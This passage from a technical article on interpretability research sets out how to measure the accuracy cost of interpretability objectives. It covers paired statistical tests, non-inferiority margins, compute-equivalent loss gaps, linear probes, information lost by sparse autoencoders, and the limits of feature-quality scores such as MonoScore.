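When two networks classify the same images, they find many of the same ones difficult, so much of the sampling error cancels out. A paired test takes advantage of this. Let b be the number of test images that only the ordinary network gets right, and c the number that only the readable network gets right. The other images don't affect the gap. The estimated task cost is (b − c)/n, and its 95% confidence interval is approximately

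(b − c)/n ± 1.96 · √[(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²] / √n.

Suppose the team in the opening example used 10,000 test images. Only the ordinary classifier was right on 225 of them, and only the readable one was right on 175, so exactly one was right on 4% of the images. The estimated drop in accuracy is 0.5 points, with an interval from about 0.1 to 0.9. If the team had ignored the pairing and treated the scores as coming from separate test sets, the interval would have run from −0.6 to 1.6, which is too wide to establish which classifier is better.

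Language models add another source of noise because they can answer the same question differently each time. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, two models scoring about 50% must differ by 11 points to reach the usual 5% significance level in an unpaired test. Comparing the models question by question reduces the required gap to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers to each question reduces it to between 2 and 4.

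A paired test can show whether two networks differ, but not whether the penalty caused the difference. On one benchmark, Wang found that models differing only in their training seed had significantly different scores more often than the test's error rate would predict. A team therefore needs to repeat the paired comparison with several seeds.

The MonoLoss accuracies aren't enough to calculate paired intervals, which also depend on how often only one of the two networks classified an image correctly. If that happened on 8% of the ImageNet images, the interval for the 0.59-point gain would run from 0.34 to 0.84 points. Publishing each network's result on every image would let other researchers calculate the actual interval.

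### Showing that a cost is small

A small experiment can easily miss a large drop in accuracy, so finding no significant drop doesn't show that there is none. The unpaired interval above includes zero, so the difference isn't significant, but it also includes a drop of 1.5 points.

*Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) compared two versions of an image recognition system, which had average accuracies of 85.17% and 85.27% over three training seeds. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.62 to +0.82 points. Another pair differed by only 0.03 points, but its interval extended more than 1.7 points in each direction. The paper says that these results don't establish equivalent performance.

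Non-inferiority testing starts from the assumption that the cost is too large and asks whether the data can rule this out. Before seeing the results, the team declares a non-inferiority margin, the largest task cost it would accept. It then claims non-inferiority only if the entire confidence interval is below the margin. With a margin of 1 point, some possible results are:

| Estimated cost | 95% interval | Significant drop? | Non-inferior? |
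|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.0 to 1.2 | No | Not shown |
| 0.1 | −0.3 to 0.5 | No | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| 1.5 | 1.1 to 1.9 | Yes | No |

The first two rows have the same estimate and neither shows a significant drop, but only the narrower interval rules out a drop of more than 1 point. The drop in the third row is probably real and also acceptable. The team must set the margin before seeing the results, because anyone who has seen an interval ending at 0.9 can choose a margin of 1. The right margin depends on what the network is for.

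When a comparison doesn't show non-inferiority, the drop in accuracy may still be small, and the team needs more data to find out. Using four times as many test images roughly halves the sampling error. Adding seeds can help even more when there are very few, because three runs give a poor estimate of the spread between runs. With the same spread, ten seeds instead of three would have narrowed the interval around the 0.10-point difference from about ±0.72 points to ±0.21. An interval calculated only from seeds still leaves out the error from the choice of test images.

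### Converting a loss gap into lost compute

For language models, task performance is often a loss in nats, and small differences in loss are hard to judge. A loss of 2.72 is less than 1% higher than a loss of 2.70. One way to make the difference meaningful is to ask how much compute an ordinary model would need to reach the worse loss. The loss of ordinary models often follows a curve of the form

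L(C) = E + A·C^(−a)

where C is the training compute, E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, A sets the scale and a determines how quickly the loss falls. If an ordinary model has loss L and an interpretable model with the same compute has a higher loss L′, an ordinary model could have reached L′ with a fraction

((L − E)/(L′ − E))^(1/a)

of the compute. With illustrative values of E = 1.7 and a = 0.05, a rise from 2.70 to 2.72 gives (1.00/1.02)²⁰, or 0.67. The interpretable model performs like an ordinary one with a third less compute.

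The answer is very sensitive to a:

| a | Compute lost |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | 48% |
| 0.05 | 33% |
| 0.10 | 18% |
| 0.15 | 12% |

It also depends on E. Keeping a at 0.05 but raising E to 2.2 would increase the lost compute from 33% to 54%.

A team can avoid much of this uncertainty by measuring the curve near the interpretable model's loss. On the original illustrative curve, an ordinary model trained with half the compute would have a loss of about 2.735, which is higher than the interpretable model's 2.72. Training that ordinary model would therefore show, without estimating E or a, that the drop in performance is equivalent to losing less than half the compute.

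A single conversion may not hold at other scales. If the interpretability objective changes how quickly loss falls with compute, the lost fraction will grow or shrink as models get larger. This may be less of a concern for one kind of sparsity. In *The Journey Matters* (2025), models that lost weights gradually during pretraining followed the same scaling relation as dense models when their size was measured as the average number of parameters over training. Those models were not built for interpretability, so a team would still need to compare its own models at several scales.

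Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, expressed the drop in performance from using a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 16 million units as an equivalent reduction in pretraining compute. When they replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the SAE's approximation, the loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The increase came from the SAE's reconstruction error, since GPT-4 itself didn't change.

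An older measure made the same SAE look almost perfect. Setting the activations to zero increases the loss, and this measure is the percentage of that increase that the SAE avoids. The SAE scored 98.2%. Both results can be true. If the original loss is 2.70, the loss with the SAE is 2.82 and the loss with zeroed activations is 9.40, then the SAE avoids 98.2% of the increase. But on the illustrative curve above, its gap of 0.12 nats corresponds to losing about 90% of the compute. Gao and colleagues preferred the compute measure because zeroing the activations increases the loss so much that even a poor SAE can score well.

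### Choosing what to match

The size of the task cost also depends on which ordinary model serves as the baseline. Suppose an interpretable model has layers of 4,000 neurons and took three units of compute to train. These invented baselines match it in different ways:

| Model | Neurons per layer | Training compute | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 4,000 | 3 | 2.70 |
| Ordinary, same loss | 1,000 | 1 | 2.70 |
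| Ordinary, same compute | 2,000 | 3 | 2.65 |
| Ordinary, same width | 4,000 | 8 | 2.60 |

The interpretable model's loss is 0.05 nats higher than the ordinary model's at equal compute and 0.10 nats higher at equal width. To reach the same loss, the interpretable model uses three times the compute.

A laboratory with a fixed training budget needs to compare models at equal compute, to see what else the same compute could have achieved. Matching width shows what a constraint does to a particular architecture. For a penalty such as MonoLoss, the two comparisons are nearly the same, since the penalty lengthened each epoch of fine-tuning on ImageNet by less than 1%. They can differ greatly for models whose feedforward layers keep only a few neurons active at a time, like those of Korznikov and colleagues. Matching loss is most useful for comparing feature quality, because otherwise a model might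 seem easier to interpret only because it has learned less.

When methods are compared at the same loss, the extra compute can depend heavily on which loss the researchers choose. Chen and colleagues adapted a language model to an SAE and compared this method with end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's predictions. On Gemma-2-2B, adaptation was about three times faster at reaching a loss of 2.60 and 20 times faster at reaching 2.57. On Llama-3.2-1B, it was about ten times faster at reaching 2.73 but only about twice as fast at reaching 2.70, and only the end-to-end SAE got below that. These results concern SAE reconstruction, but the same problem can affect a comparison of base models. Plotting loss against compute for both methods avoids relying on one arbitrary point.

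The baseline should also get as much tuning as the interpretable model. If a team tries four penalty weights but trains the ordinary network only once, the interpretable network has four chances to get a good result. The team could also try, for example, four learning rates for the ordinary network, then use separate validation images to choose the best setting for each network.

### Losses that an average hides

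A network can become much worse at something important while its overall accuracy barely changes. ImageNet's 50,000 validation images cover 1,000 classes, or about 50 images per class. If accuracy on one class falls from 80% to 40%, the network gets 20 more images wrong, and overall accuracy drops by only 0.04 points. That drop is well below the sampling error in overall accuracy, but the errors would matter to someone who uses the network mainly to recognise that class.

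Checking every class separately produces noisy estimates and false alarms. With only 50 images of a class, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of almost 6 points. A test that wrongly flags 2.5% of unaffected classes will flag about 25 of the 1,000 even when the penalty has done no harm. A better approach is to choose a few important groups of classes before training and collect enough images of each to measure a drop.

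Theory gives a reason to expect the drop in performance to be uneven. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, a penalty that removed superposition made the networks drop their less important features and keep the others. A language model might similarly lose information it rarely needs. If the loss rises by 5 nats on one token in a million, the average loss rises by only 0.000005 nats, even though the model may have lost a fact completely.

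An average can also hide a drop in performance on hard tasks. Suppose a test has 900 easy questions and 100 hard ones. An ordinary model gets 90% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones right, while an interpretable model gets 91% and 20%. The interpretable model answers a third fewer hard questions correctly, but its overall score is only 0.1 points lower, at 83.9% instead of 84.0%.

Other properties may also vary much more between seeds than accuracy does. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured certified robustness, which counts the inputs where small changes provably can't alter the network's answer. Across ten seeds, the standard deviation was 28.8%, compared with 0.1% for the accuracy of Picard's ImageNet networks. Comparing methods' robustness using one run of each could therefore be almost meaningless, even if one run would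 estimate accuracy well.

Networks with nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test images can differ more on unfamiliar ones. Jordan trained 1,000 ResNet-18s on ImageNet, changing only the seed, and estimated that the standard deviation of their underlying accuracy was 0.034 points for images like those in the standard validation set, but 0.257 points for sketches of the same kinds of object. A team would therefore need more training runs, as well as a separate test set, to find out whether a penalty makes a network worse at recognising sketches.

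## Linear probe accuracy as a check on what was kept

A task accuracy test covers only the labels it includes. A network trained with an interpretability objective could match an ordinary network on that test and still lack information that someone will want later. Linear probes can detect some of these losses, because a team can fit one for any property it can label.

### How to compare two networks

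To compare two image classifiers, the team freezes both and fits a linear probe to the same layer of each. Both probes should use the same photographs, labels, loss and train-test split.

Probes on different networks may need different regularisation strengths. Most probes include a penalty on large weights to reduce overfitting, and its effect depends on the scale of the activations. If interpretability training halves every activation, a probe needs weights twice as large to make the same predictions, so a penalty on the squared weights becomes four times as large. The probe may then do worse even though the network has lost no information. To avoid this, the team can rescale each neuron's activations to the same variance and choose the penalty strength separately for each network on validation photographs.

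Networks of different widths are harder to compare. If a layer has 8,192 neurons in the interpretable network and 1,024 in the ordinary one, the interpretable network's probe has eight times as many weights. The extra weights may help when there are many training examples and cause overfitting when there are few, so the comparison is worth repeating with different amounts of data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared different kinds of probe on a language model using 20 training set sizes, from 2 to 1,024 examples.

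A probe on the last layer before the classifier tests what information the classifier can use, while a probe on an earlier layer can show where information disappears. If the method adds a layer, as MonoLoss does, the team can probe on both sides of it. A property that is readable only before the new layer was lost in that layer.

A gap between two probes also needs the same paired tests and repeated seeds as a gap in task accuracy.

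### Four possible results

With the ordinary network as the baseline, there are four combinations:

| Task accuracy | Probe accuracy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No damage detected |
| Same | Lower | The network lost information that the task didn't need |
| Lower | Same | The information is still there, but the output head uses it badly |
| Lower | Lower | General damage |

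The output head, the final part of the network, turns features into an answer. If it is causing the accuracy loss, the repair may take little compute. Suppose the interpretable network is 78.0% accurate and the ordinary network is 80.3% accurate. The team could freeze everything except the last layer and train a new linear classifier in its place on the original labels. If accuracy returns to 80.3%, the features were fine. If it stays at 78.0%, the loss happened earlier in the network, or the features have changed in a way that a linear classifier can't use.

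When only the probe gets worse, whether the loss matters depends on how people will use the network. In the earlier indoor-outdoor example, it would matter to someone who planned to reuse the features to sort photographs by location, but not to someone who only needs the original labels.

When the interpretability objective lowers both task accuracy and probe accuracy, it may have damaged the network or only slowed its learning. To find out which, the team can stop training the ordinary network early, when its task accuracy matches the interpretable network's. If the two networks then have the same probe accuracy, the interpretable one seems to need more training. If the interpretable network's probe accuracy is lower, slower learning doesn't fully explain the loss.

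A linear probe can miss information stored in another form, so a drop in its accuracy doesn't prove that the information is gone. Suppose two neurons have the values (0, 0) or (1, 1) for indoor photographs and (0, 1) or (1, 0) for outdoor ones. Together, the values determine whether a photograph is indoor or outdoor, but no straight line separates the groups. A probe with a hidden layer could separate them. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) point out that the features of self-supervised networks, which learn without labels, needn't be linearly separable by class. They found that probes with two or three layers consistently classified images more accurately than linear ones.

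### Concepts outside the training labels

A probe for the labels that the network was trained on mostly repeats the test of task accuracy, and it is likely to miss the kind of damage that some interpretability objectives might cause. For example, a penalty that pushes each neuron to respond to similar images could produce a neuron that responds almost only to goldfish, while the network loses information about which way the fish are facing or how many there are. A probe for the 1,000 ImageNet classes wouldn't detect that loss.

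The team should therefore probe for properties that vary within a class, such as the number of objects, their orientation, the background and the lighting. It should also run probes on datasets with categories that were absent from training, such as satellite photographs or flower species. As with groups of classes, the team should choose the most important probes before seeing the results.

A network can be less accurate on its original task and still have features that are more useful for other tasks. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman and colleagues (2020) studied networks trained to resist adversarial attacks. These networks were less accurate on ImageNet than ordinary ones, but they often did better when the researchers froze them and trained linear classifiers on their features for other image datasets. Adversarial training isn't an interpretability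 objective, so this isn't evidence that an interpretability penalty would have the same effect.

### Why a probe can't detect monosemantic neurons

Suppose a photograph may contain wheels, fur, both or neither. Let w be 1 if there are wheels and 0 if not, and let f do the same for fur. Network A has one neuron for each feature, and network B mixes them:

| Photograph | A, neuron 1 (w) | A, neuron 2 (f) | B, neuron 1 (w + f) | B, neuron 2 (w − f) |
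|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wheels only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fur only | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Both of A's neurons are monosemantic and neither of B's is. A linear probe can find wheels in A by reading neuron 1 alone. In B, it can average the two neurons' activations, which gives ½(w + f) + ½(w − f) = w. The two probes produce the same number for every photograph.

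The same argument works for any invertible linear mixing. Let h be the activations of one network and h′ = Mh those of another, where M is an invertible matrix. A probe on the first network computes p·h + b, where p contains its weights and b is a constant. If a probe on the second uses the weights p′ = (M⁻¹)ᵀp, then

p′·h′ + b = p·(M⁻¹Mh) + b = p·h + b.

Linear probes on the two networks can therefore make the same predictions, so the lowest possible loss is the same for both. If an interpretability objective turned network B into network A, the accuracy of the best unregularised probe would not change.

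Regularisation weakens this result. A penalty on squared weights is unaffected by rotating the activations, but it can favour one network over another if the mixing stretches some directions and shrinks others. An L1 penalty also favours probes that need only a few neurons. A regularised probe might therefore do slightly better on network A, but the difference would be a poor measure of how monosemantic its neurons are.

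A similar symmetry helps explain why self-supervised image networks often have neurons that are hard to interpret. Contrastive learning trains a network to give two versions of the same image similar embeddings and different images dissimilar ones. Its loss depends on dot products between embeddings, which don't change if all the embeddings rotate together. The loss is therefore the same for interpretable neurons as for a rotated mixture of them.

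Yifei Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*, broke this symmetry by requiring every activation to be zero or positive, which rules out most rotations because they would make some activations negative. They reported that neurons were easier to interpret and that linear probes were about as accurate as before or slightly more so. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, later used this method to train an image network because it produces both monosemantic and polysemantic features.

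*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent example of how accuracy and monosemanticity can diverge. The method splits each neuron of a trained network into several subunits. It finds the image regions that activate the neuron most, measures how much each neuron in the previous layer contributed to each activation, and groups regions with similar contributions. Each group gets its own subunit, and the method divides the neuron's incoming weights among the subunits.

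Suppose a neuron computes 0.8 times a "dog" signal plus 0.6 times a "violin" signal. The method might split it into one subunit that computes 0.8 times "dog" and another that computes 0.6 times "violin". The two subunits add up to the original activation. If a probe gave the original neuron a weight of 3, a probe on the subunits could give both a weight of 3 and make the same predictions. The method can therefore preserve probe accuracy whether or not the subunits are monosemantic.

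Bağcı and colleagues compared their method with several SAEs on the image network DINOv2. They replaced the network's activations with each method's reconstruction and measured classification accuracy. Their coherence score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how similar the network's own representations are for the images that activate a unit most:

| Units | Accuracy | Reconstruction R² | Coherence |
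|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 84.3% | 100% | 36.2 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 84.3% | 99.97% | 22.6 |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 82.9% | 90.3% | 56.9 |
| DUNE subunits | 84.3% | 100% | 64.9 |

The JumpReLU SAE preserved accuracy almost perfectly, so it would look as good as DUNE on accuracy alone, but its units were less coherent than the neurons it was supposed to clarify. DUNE has drawbacks that neither column shows. Its subunits are active on most inputs, some of their activations are negative, and subunits from different neurons can represent the same concept. In this test, there were also up to eight times as many units to examine as in the original layer.

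### Probes that read only a few units

The accuracy of a probe that can read only one neuron does depend on how the features are arranged. In the example with wheels and fur, a threshold on neuron 1 of network A detects wheels with 100% accuracy. If all four kinds of photograph are equally common, no threshold on either neuron of network B exceeds 75%. An objective that turned B into A would therefore raise the accuracy of the best single-neuron probe from 75% to 100%, while the full probe stayed at 100%.

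Single-neuron probes can also mislead. A neuron that responds to both wheels and Arabic script will look like a perfect wheel detector if the probe's photographs contain no Arabic script. A network might also represent "dog" with a perfectly monosemantic neuron for each breed, and none of them would detect all dogs. Letting the probe use a few more neurons solves the second problem, but also makes it easier for the probe to assemble a concept from polysemantic neurons.

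Kantamneni and colleagues used this approach with SAEs on the language model Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, they found the k SAE units whose average activation differed most between examples with and without the concept. They fitted a linear classifier to those units alone, usually with k at 16 or 128. Their 113 tasks included recognising front-page headlines and deciding whether one sentence follows logically from another.

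The restricted probes can be easy to understand. One probe had to decide whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". Among its eight selected units, one responded to mentions of living rooms and another to materials used in scientific experiments. A language model ranked the units by relevance, and the researchers removed the less relevant ones. With only the top unit left, the probe did slightly better on test sentences in another language.

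However, these probes were generally less accurate than ordinary ones on the model's full activations. The researchers simulated someone who uses validation data to pick the best method for each task. With plenty of training data, this person chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and having that option slightly lowered average performance on the test data. SAE probes also gave no improvement on average when training examples were scarce or one class was much more common, and they often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. A team looking for lost information should therefore probe the full activations. Restricted probes are more useful for checking whether a few units hold the information.

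Another test is to delete units. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) trained linear probes to recognise 100 image classes from SAE units. For each class, they set the units with the largest probe weights to zero and measured how much the accuracy on that class fell. They did this for 18 SAEs on each of three image encoders. When they deleted a single unit, accuracy fell further for SAEs with higher average monosemanticity. The correlation was between 0.72 and 0.88, depending on the encoder and which monosemanticity score was used. When they deleted 16 or 32 units, the relationship was no longer significant for CLIP, one of the three encoders.

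### Information that sparse autoencoders lose

Filus and Pokuciński also compared probes on the encoders' original features with probes on SAE units. The difference isn't a task cost but the class information that someone loses by working with the SAE. The table gives the results for Top-k SAEs with four times as many units as the encoder has features. K is the number of units active for each image:

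| Encoder | Original features | K = 10 | K = 32 | K = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 93.1% | 90.3% | 91.5% | 92.0% |
| CLIP | 89.8% | 69.0% | 84.9% | 86.9% |
| BLIP2 | 96.5% | 90.3% | 94.7% | 94.9% |

Every SAE reduced the probe's accuracy, and the sparsest ones reduced it most. Reconstruction scores predicted the size of the drop poorly. With K = 10, R² was 0.70 for DINOv3 and 0.71 for CLIP, but probe accuracy fell by about 3 points for DINOv3 and 21 for CLIP. R² weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, and the difference between two similar classes may account for very little of that variation. Some of the drop may also come from the probes, which were all trained with the same settings for at most 25 iterations. That may not have been enough for every SAE.

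Cui and colleagues show with an example how an SAE can lose information that the neurons contain. Three features share two neurons, in directions spaced evenly around a circle. When the features have strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the neurons' activations are 0.17 and 0.3. The SAE that is optimal under the paper's assumptions turns these into three units with activations of 0.3, 0 and 0. If the last two features swap strengths, the neurons' activations become −0.17 and 0.3, but the SAE's units keep the same activations, so only a probe on the neurons could tell the two inputs apart. They prove that this problem disappears when features are so sparse that almost no input contains more than one.

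For most networks, nobody has a complete list of the information an SAE should recover, but board games come closer to providing one. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) studied two small language models, one trained on lists of moves from chess games and the other on lists of moves from Othello games. The models never saw a board, but linear probes could read the positions of the pieces from their activations.

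The researchers defined 768 properties for chess, one for each type of piece on each square, such as "there is a white knight on f3". They scored each detector by F1, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. Coverage is the F1 score of the best single SAE unit for each property, averaged over the properties. Board reconstruction uses several units together, predicting a piece on a square if any unit that is at least 95% reliable for that property is active.

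| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on an untrained model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe on the trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Although coverage was low, reconstruction was much better, so groups of units contained much of the information about the board that single units lacked. For example, a unit might respond to a common arrangement of several pieces that includes a knight on f3. Whenever the unit is active, there is a knight on f3, but the unit stays inactive when a knight is there in other arrangements.

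Karvonen and colleagues conclude from the remaining gap that SAEs don't capture everything in the model's activations. Part of the gap could also come from the simple rule for combining units. A linear probe fitted to the SAE's units would help separate the two explanations. If it also scored 0.98, the units would contain the information and the rule would be failing to extract it. The researchers' probes also had an advantage because they were trained on the correct board positions, while the SAEs were trained without labels.

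### Information that the network doesn't use

*Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) found that even a very accurate probe can point in a direction the network hardly uses.

They studied probes that predict a number, fitted by least squares with a penalty λ on the squared weights. This λ belongs to the probe and is separate from the penalty weight used to train a base model. Along each principal direction of the activations, the probe's weight is

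weight = c / (v + λ/n)

where c is the covariance between the activation and the target, v is the variance of the activation along that direction, and n is the number of examples.

Suppose the network represents the target along a direction with a variance of 1 and a covariance with the target of 0.5. Another direction is unrelated to the target and has a variance of only 0.0001. In a sample of 100 examples, its covariance with the target might be 0.001 by chance. Without a penalty, the first direction gets a weight of 0.5 and the second gets 0.001/0.0001 = 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the irrelevant direction. With λ = 1, the weights are about 0.50 and 0.10. The irrelevant direction barely affects the probe's predictions in either case, because the activations hardly vary along it. But changing the activations along the unpenalised probe's direction would mostly change something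 the network does not use.

The researchers tested this on a small transformer trained on sequences from an artificial process with three hidden states. To predict the next symbol well, the network has to track how likely each state is, so the researchers could calculate the correct output for any set of probabilities. They used each probe to change the probabilities represented in the activations, then checked whether the output changed to match. The error was 0.214 with the unpenalised probe and 0.002 with a penalised one. Yet the unpenalised probe was about ten times better at predicting the probabilities, even on sequences it hadn't seen.

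They also fitted probes for people's birth years to Llama-2-7B. In each test, they took the model's activations for one person and replaced the component along the probe's direction with another person's. If the model uses that direction, its prediction should move towards the other person's decade of birth. The unpenalised probe left the error at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A penalised probe reduced it to 7.1, and a direction trained to change the output reduced it to 6.4.

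These results suggest choosing the probe's penalty, λ, according to the question. To find out what can be read from a network, the team should choose the λ that gives the best predictions on validation data. To find a direction that the network uses, Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the λ that gives the most effective interventions, even if the probe then predicts less accurately. Their evidence comes from one small transformer and one language model, and covers only probes that predict numbers, whereas most probes classify.

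Equal probe accuracy doesn't guarantee that an ordinary network and an interpretable one make equal use of the information. A probe might tell indoor from outdoor photographs 95% of the time on both networks, even if only one uses the distinction to recognise furniture. Interventions on each network could reveal the difference.

### What the probe adds

A probe can also learn the task itself from information that is only loosely related to it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label and training the probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. They then compared the probe's accuracy on this control task with its accuracy on the real task. A large gap is better evidence than high accuracy alone that the network represents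 the property, because the probe couldn't have done as well by memorising.

A similar control for images could assign each ImageNet class at random to group A or B, so that goldfish and ambulances might be in A and spaniels in B. Suppose a probe sorts new photographs into "animal" and "object" with 96% accuracy, but also sorts them into the random groups with 93% accuracy. The network clearly contains information about the classes, but the 96% is weak evidence that it represents "animal" as a feature. The evidence would be much stronger if the probe scored only 60% on the random groups. The control is particularly useful when the interpretable network is wider than the ordinary one, because its probe has more weights and can memorise more.

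Even two probes that always make the same predictions can give different explanations of them. A softmax classifier turns class scores into probabilities that depend only on the differences between the scores. Scores of 2 and 1 give the first class a probability of 73%, and so do scores of 7 and 6. Adding the same vector to every class's weights shifts all the scores for an image by the same amount, so the predictions and the loss stay the same. But it can change the explanations, because many explanation methods use the weights to calculate which parts of an image supported a prediction.

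Gairola and colleagues showed the problem by comparing two equivalent probes on the same frozen network. They arranged images of different classes in a grid and measured how much of the positive evidence for a class fell on the image of that class. The share was 65.7% for one probe and 11.9% for the other.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for softmax classifiers, assigns such probes the same loss. Binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so raising the scores of the wrong classes increases the loss. Probes trained this way gave explanations that located objects more accurately across several kinds of pretraining and explanation method.

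If a team fits cross-entropy probes to an ordinary network and an interpretable one, the explanations for the interpretable network might therefore be clearer only because its probe happened to get more convenient weights. Using binary cross-entropy for both probes would remove this particular ambiguity.

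## Measuring the gain in feature quality

A team that accepts a drop in task performance needs evidence that the network became easier to understand. Nobody can measure that directly, so researchers use several kinds of score, each of which captures only part of it:

| Score | What it measures | What a good score can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Image similarity, such as MonoScore | How alike the images that activate a unit are | The encoder may treat unrelated images as similar |
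| Class purity | The share of a unit's images that belong to one class | The unit may miss most examples of its concept |
| Automated explanation score | How well a written description predicts when a unit is active | The description may fail at the unit's natural frequency |
| SAE sparsity and error | How few units can rebuild the activations, and how accurately | The network may have learned less |
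| Circuit size | How few parts can perform a task | The complete network may perform the task differently |
| Human judgement | How well people can locate or describe a feature | Knowing the feature may not help anyone use the network |

### The choice of encoder

MonoScore depends on which encoder compares the images. Filus and Pokuciński found that the average similarity between two images was 0.52 with CLIP, 0.33 with BLIP2 and 0.07 with DINOv3. A unit that responded to images at random would have a MonoScore close to that encoder's average. A score of 0.5 would therefore be no better than chance with CLIP, but high with DINOv3. When they scored a set of SAEs with all three encoders, CLIP consistently gave the highest scores and DINOv3 the lowest.

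A team could correct for this by measuring how far a score lies between the encoder's average and 1. The halfway point is 0.76 with CLIP and about 0.54 with DINOv3. This puts the encoders' scores on a similar scale, but one encoder may still give a high score to a pair of images that the other scores low.

Filus and Pokuciński propose a score that needs neither an encoder nor labels. They represent each image by the set of SAE units it activates, and score a unit by the average similarity of these sets across pairs of images that activate the unit. For example, if one image activates units 1, 4 and 7 and another activates units 1, 4 and 9, they share two of four distinct units, so their similarity is 0.5.

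The correlation between this score and MonoScore ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 across the SAEs for DINOv3, and from 0.22 to 0.90 across those for CLIP. In one case, a DINOv3 unit that responded to animals, textures, boats and food had a higher MonoScore than a unit that responded to islands and musical instruments, but a lower value on the new score (0.05 versus 0.12).

If an SAE contains several near-copies of a unit, any image that activates one will tend to activate the others, which raises the new score without making any unit clearer. Both scores are also lower for concepts that appear in varied settings. A unit that responds only to the colour red might be perfectly monosemantic but still score low, because images of strawberries and fire engines are not very similar.

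### Training on the score you report

MonoLoss rewards a high MonoScore, so a higher MonoScore after training mainly shows that the training worked. Testing on new images rules out that the network memorised the training images, but not that it exploited a flaw in the score. Suppose the encoder gives guitars and paddles nearly the same embedding. A unit that responds to both will look monosemantic on new images too, and MonoLoss won't train the network to separate them.

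A second encoder that distinguishes guitars from paddles would expose the problem. Suppose training with one encoder raises MonoScore by 0.15. If the score rises by only 0.01 and 0.02 when computed with two other encoders, the improvement is probably a quirk of the first encoder. Rises of 0.13 and 0.14 would make that unlikely. Encoders trained on similar data may share flaws, so the team also needs a measure that doesn't use embeddings. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues acknowledge that MonoScore is sensitive to embedding quality and suggest using several encoders in future work.

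Keeping the network with the highest MonoScore also inflates that score, just as choosing the best λ inflates the measured accuracy. The team can avoid both problems by setting aside one measure that it doesn't use for training or selection.

### Cleaner or only narrower?

In the earlier MonoLoss comparison, one classifier unit responded to 2,837 images without the penalty and another responded to 73 with it. Each ranked tenth by MonoScore in its own network, but they may represent different concepts. In a similar comparison of two SAEs, one unit responded to operating rooms, shoes and football, while the unit of the same rank in the other SAE responded to cats.

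The drop from 2,837 images to 73 could mean that the second unit is cleaner or only that it is narrower. Suppose the test set contains 80 ambulances, and the unit responds to 70 of them (88%) and only three other images. Now suppose instead that the test set contains 1,000 dogs, and the unit responds to 73 of them, all spaniels on grass. It makes no false detections but misses 93% of the dogs. Both units could have a high MonoScore. To tell them apart, the team has to measure how many examples of the concept the unit finds, as the F1 scores for the chess models did.

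Class purity can't settle the question because it also favours units that respond to few images. ImageNet's validation set has about 50 images per class, so a unit that responds to 2,837 images can have a purity of at most 1.8%, whatever it represents, while one that responds to 73 can reach 68%. Any unit with a purity of 72% must respond to fewer than 70 images.

Other evidence from the MonoLoss experiments suggests that at least some units became cleaner. In an SAE trained without MonoLoss, one unit responded most strongly to polar bears and ice, but its weaker responses included sports and food. In an SAE trained with MonoLoss, the unit with the same number responded mostly to bears in both its strong and weak responses.

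Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues also calculated a purity score that weights strong activations more heavily. For the BatchTopK SAE on the supervised vision transformer, weighted purity was 0.331 without MonoLoss, compared with 0.152 when every activation counted equally, so the weak activations were less pure than the strong ones. With MonoLoss, weighted purity was 0.795 and unweighted purity was 0.723. The smaller gap is consistent with MonoLoss removing unrelated weak responses, but it doesn't show how many related ones were also removed.

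Purity also depends on the labels. With the same type of SAE, it rose by 0.57 for this encoder, which was trained with image labels, but only by 0.32 for CLIP and 0.09 for SigLIP2. This may partly be because the first encoder's features already lined up with classes. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues present purity only as a measure of relative improvement, because ImageNet's label bias affects it.

### Descriptions that work only on a balanced test

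An automated explanation score can make a vague description look accurate. In the tests that Korznikov and colleagues used for their sparse language models, half of the new passages activated the neuron. On such a test, a description that identifies 90% of the passages that activate a neuron and wrongly picks out 10% of the others scores 0.9.

If the neuron is active in only one passage in a thousand, a million ordinary passages will contain 1,000 that activate it. The description will match 900 of these and 99,900 others, so more than 99% of its matches will be wrong. The balanced test is still useful for comparing networks, but a team that wants to rely on the descriptions should also test them on passages sampled at their natural frequency.

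Even a perfect description of when a neuron is active doesn't explain how the neuron affects the output. Two neurons could both respond to the word "not", but one could reverse the meaning of the next phrase while the other has almost no effect.

### Why a weaker model can look more interpretable

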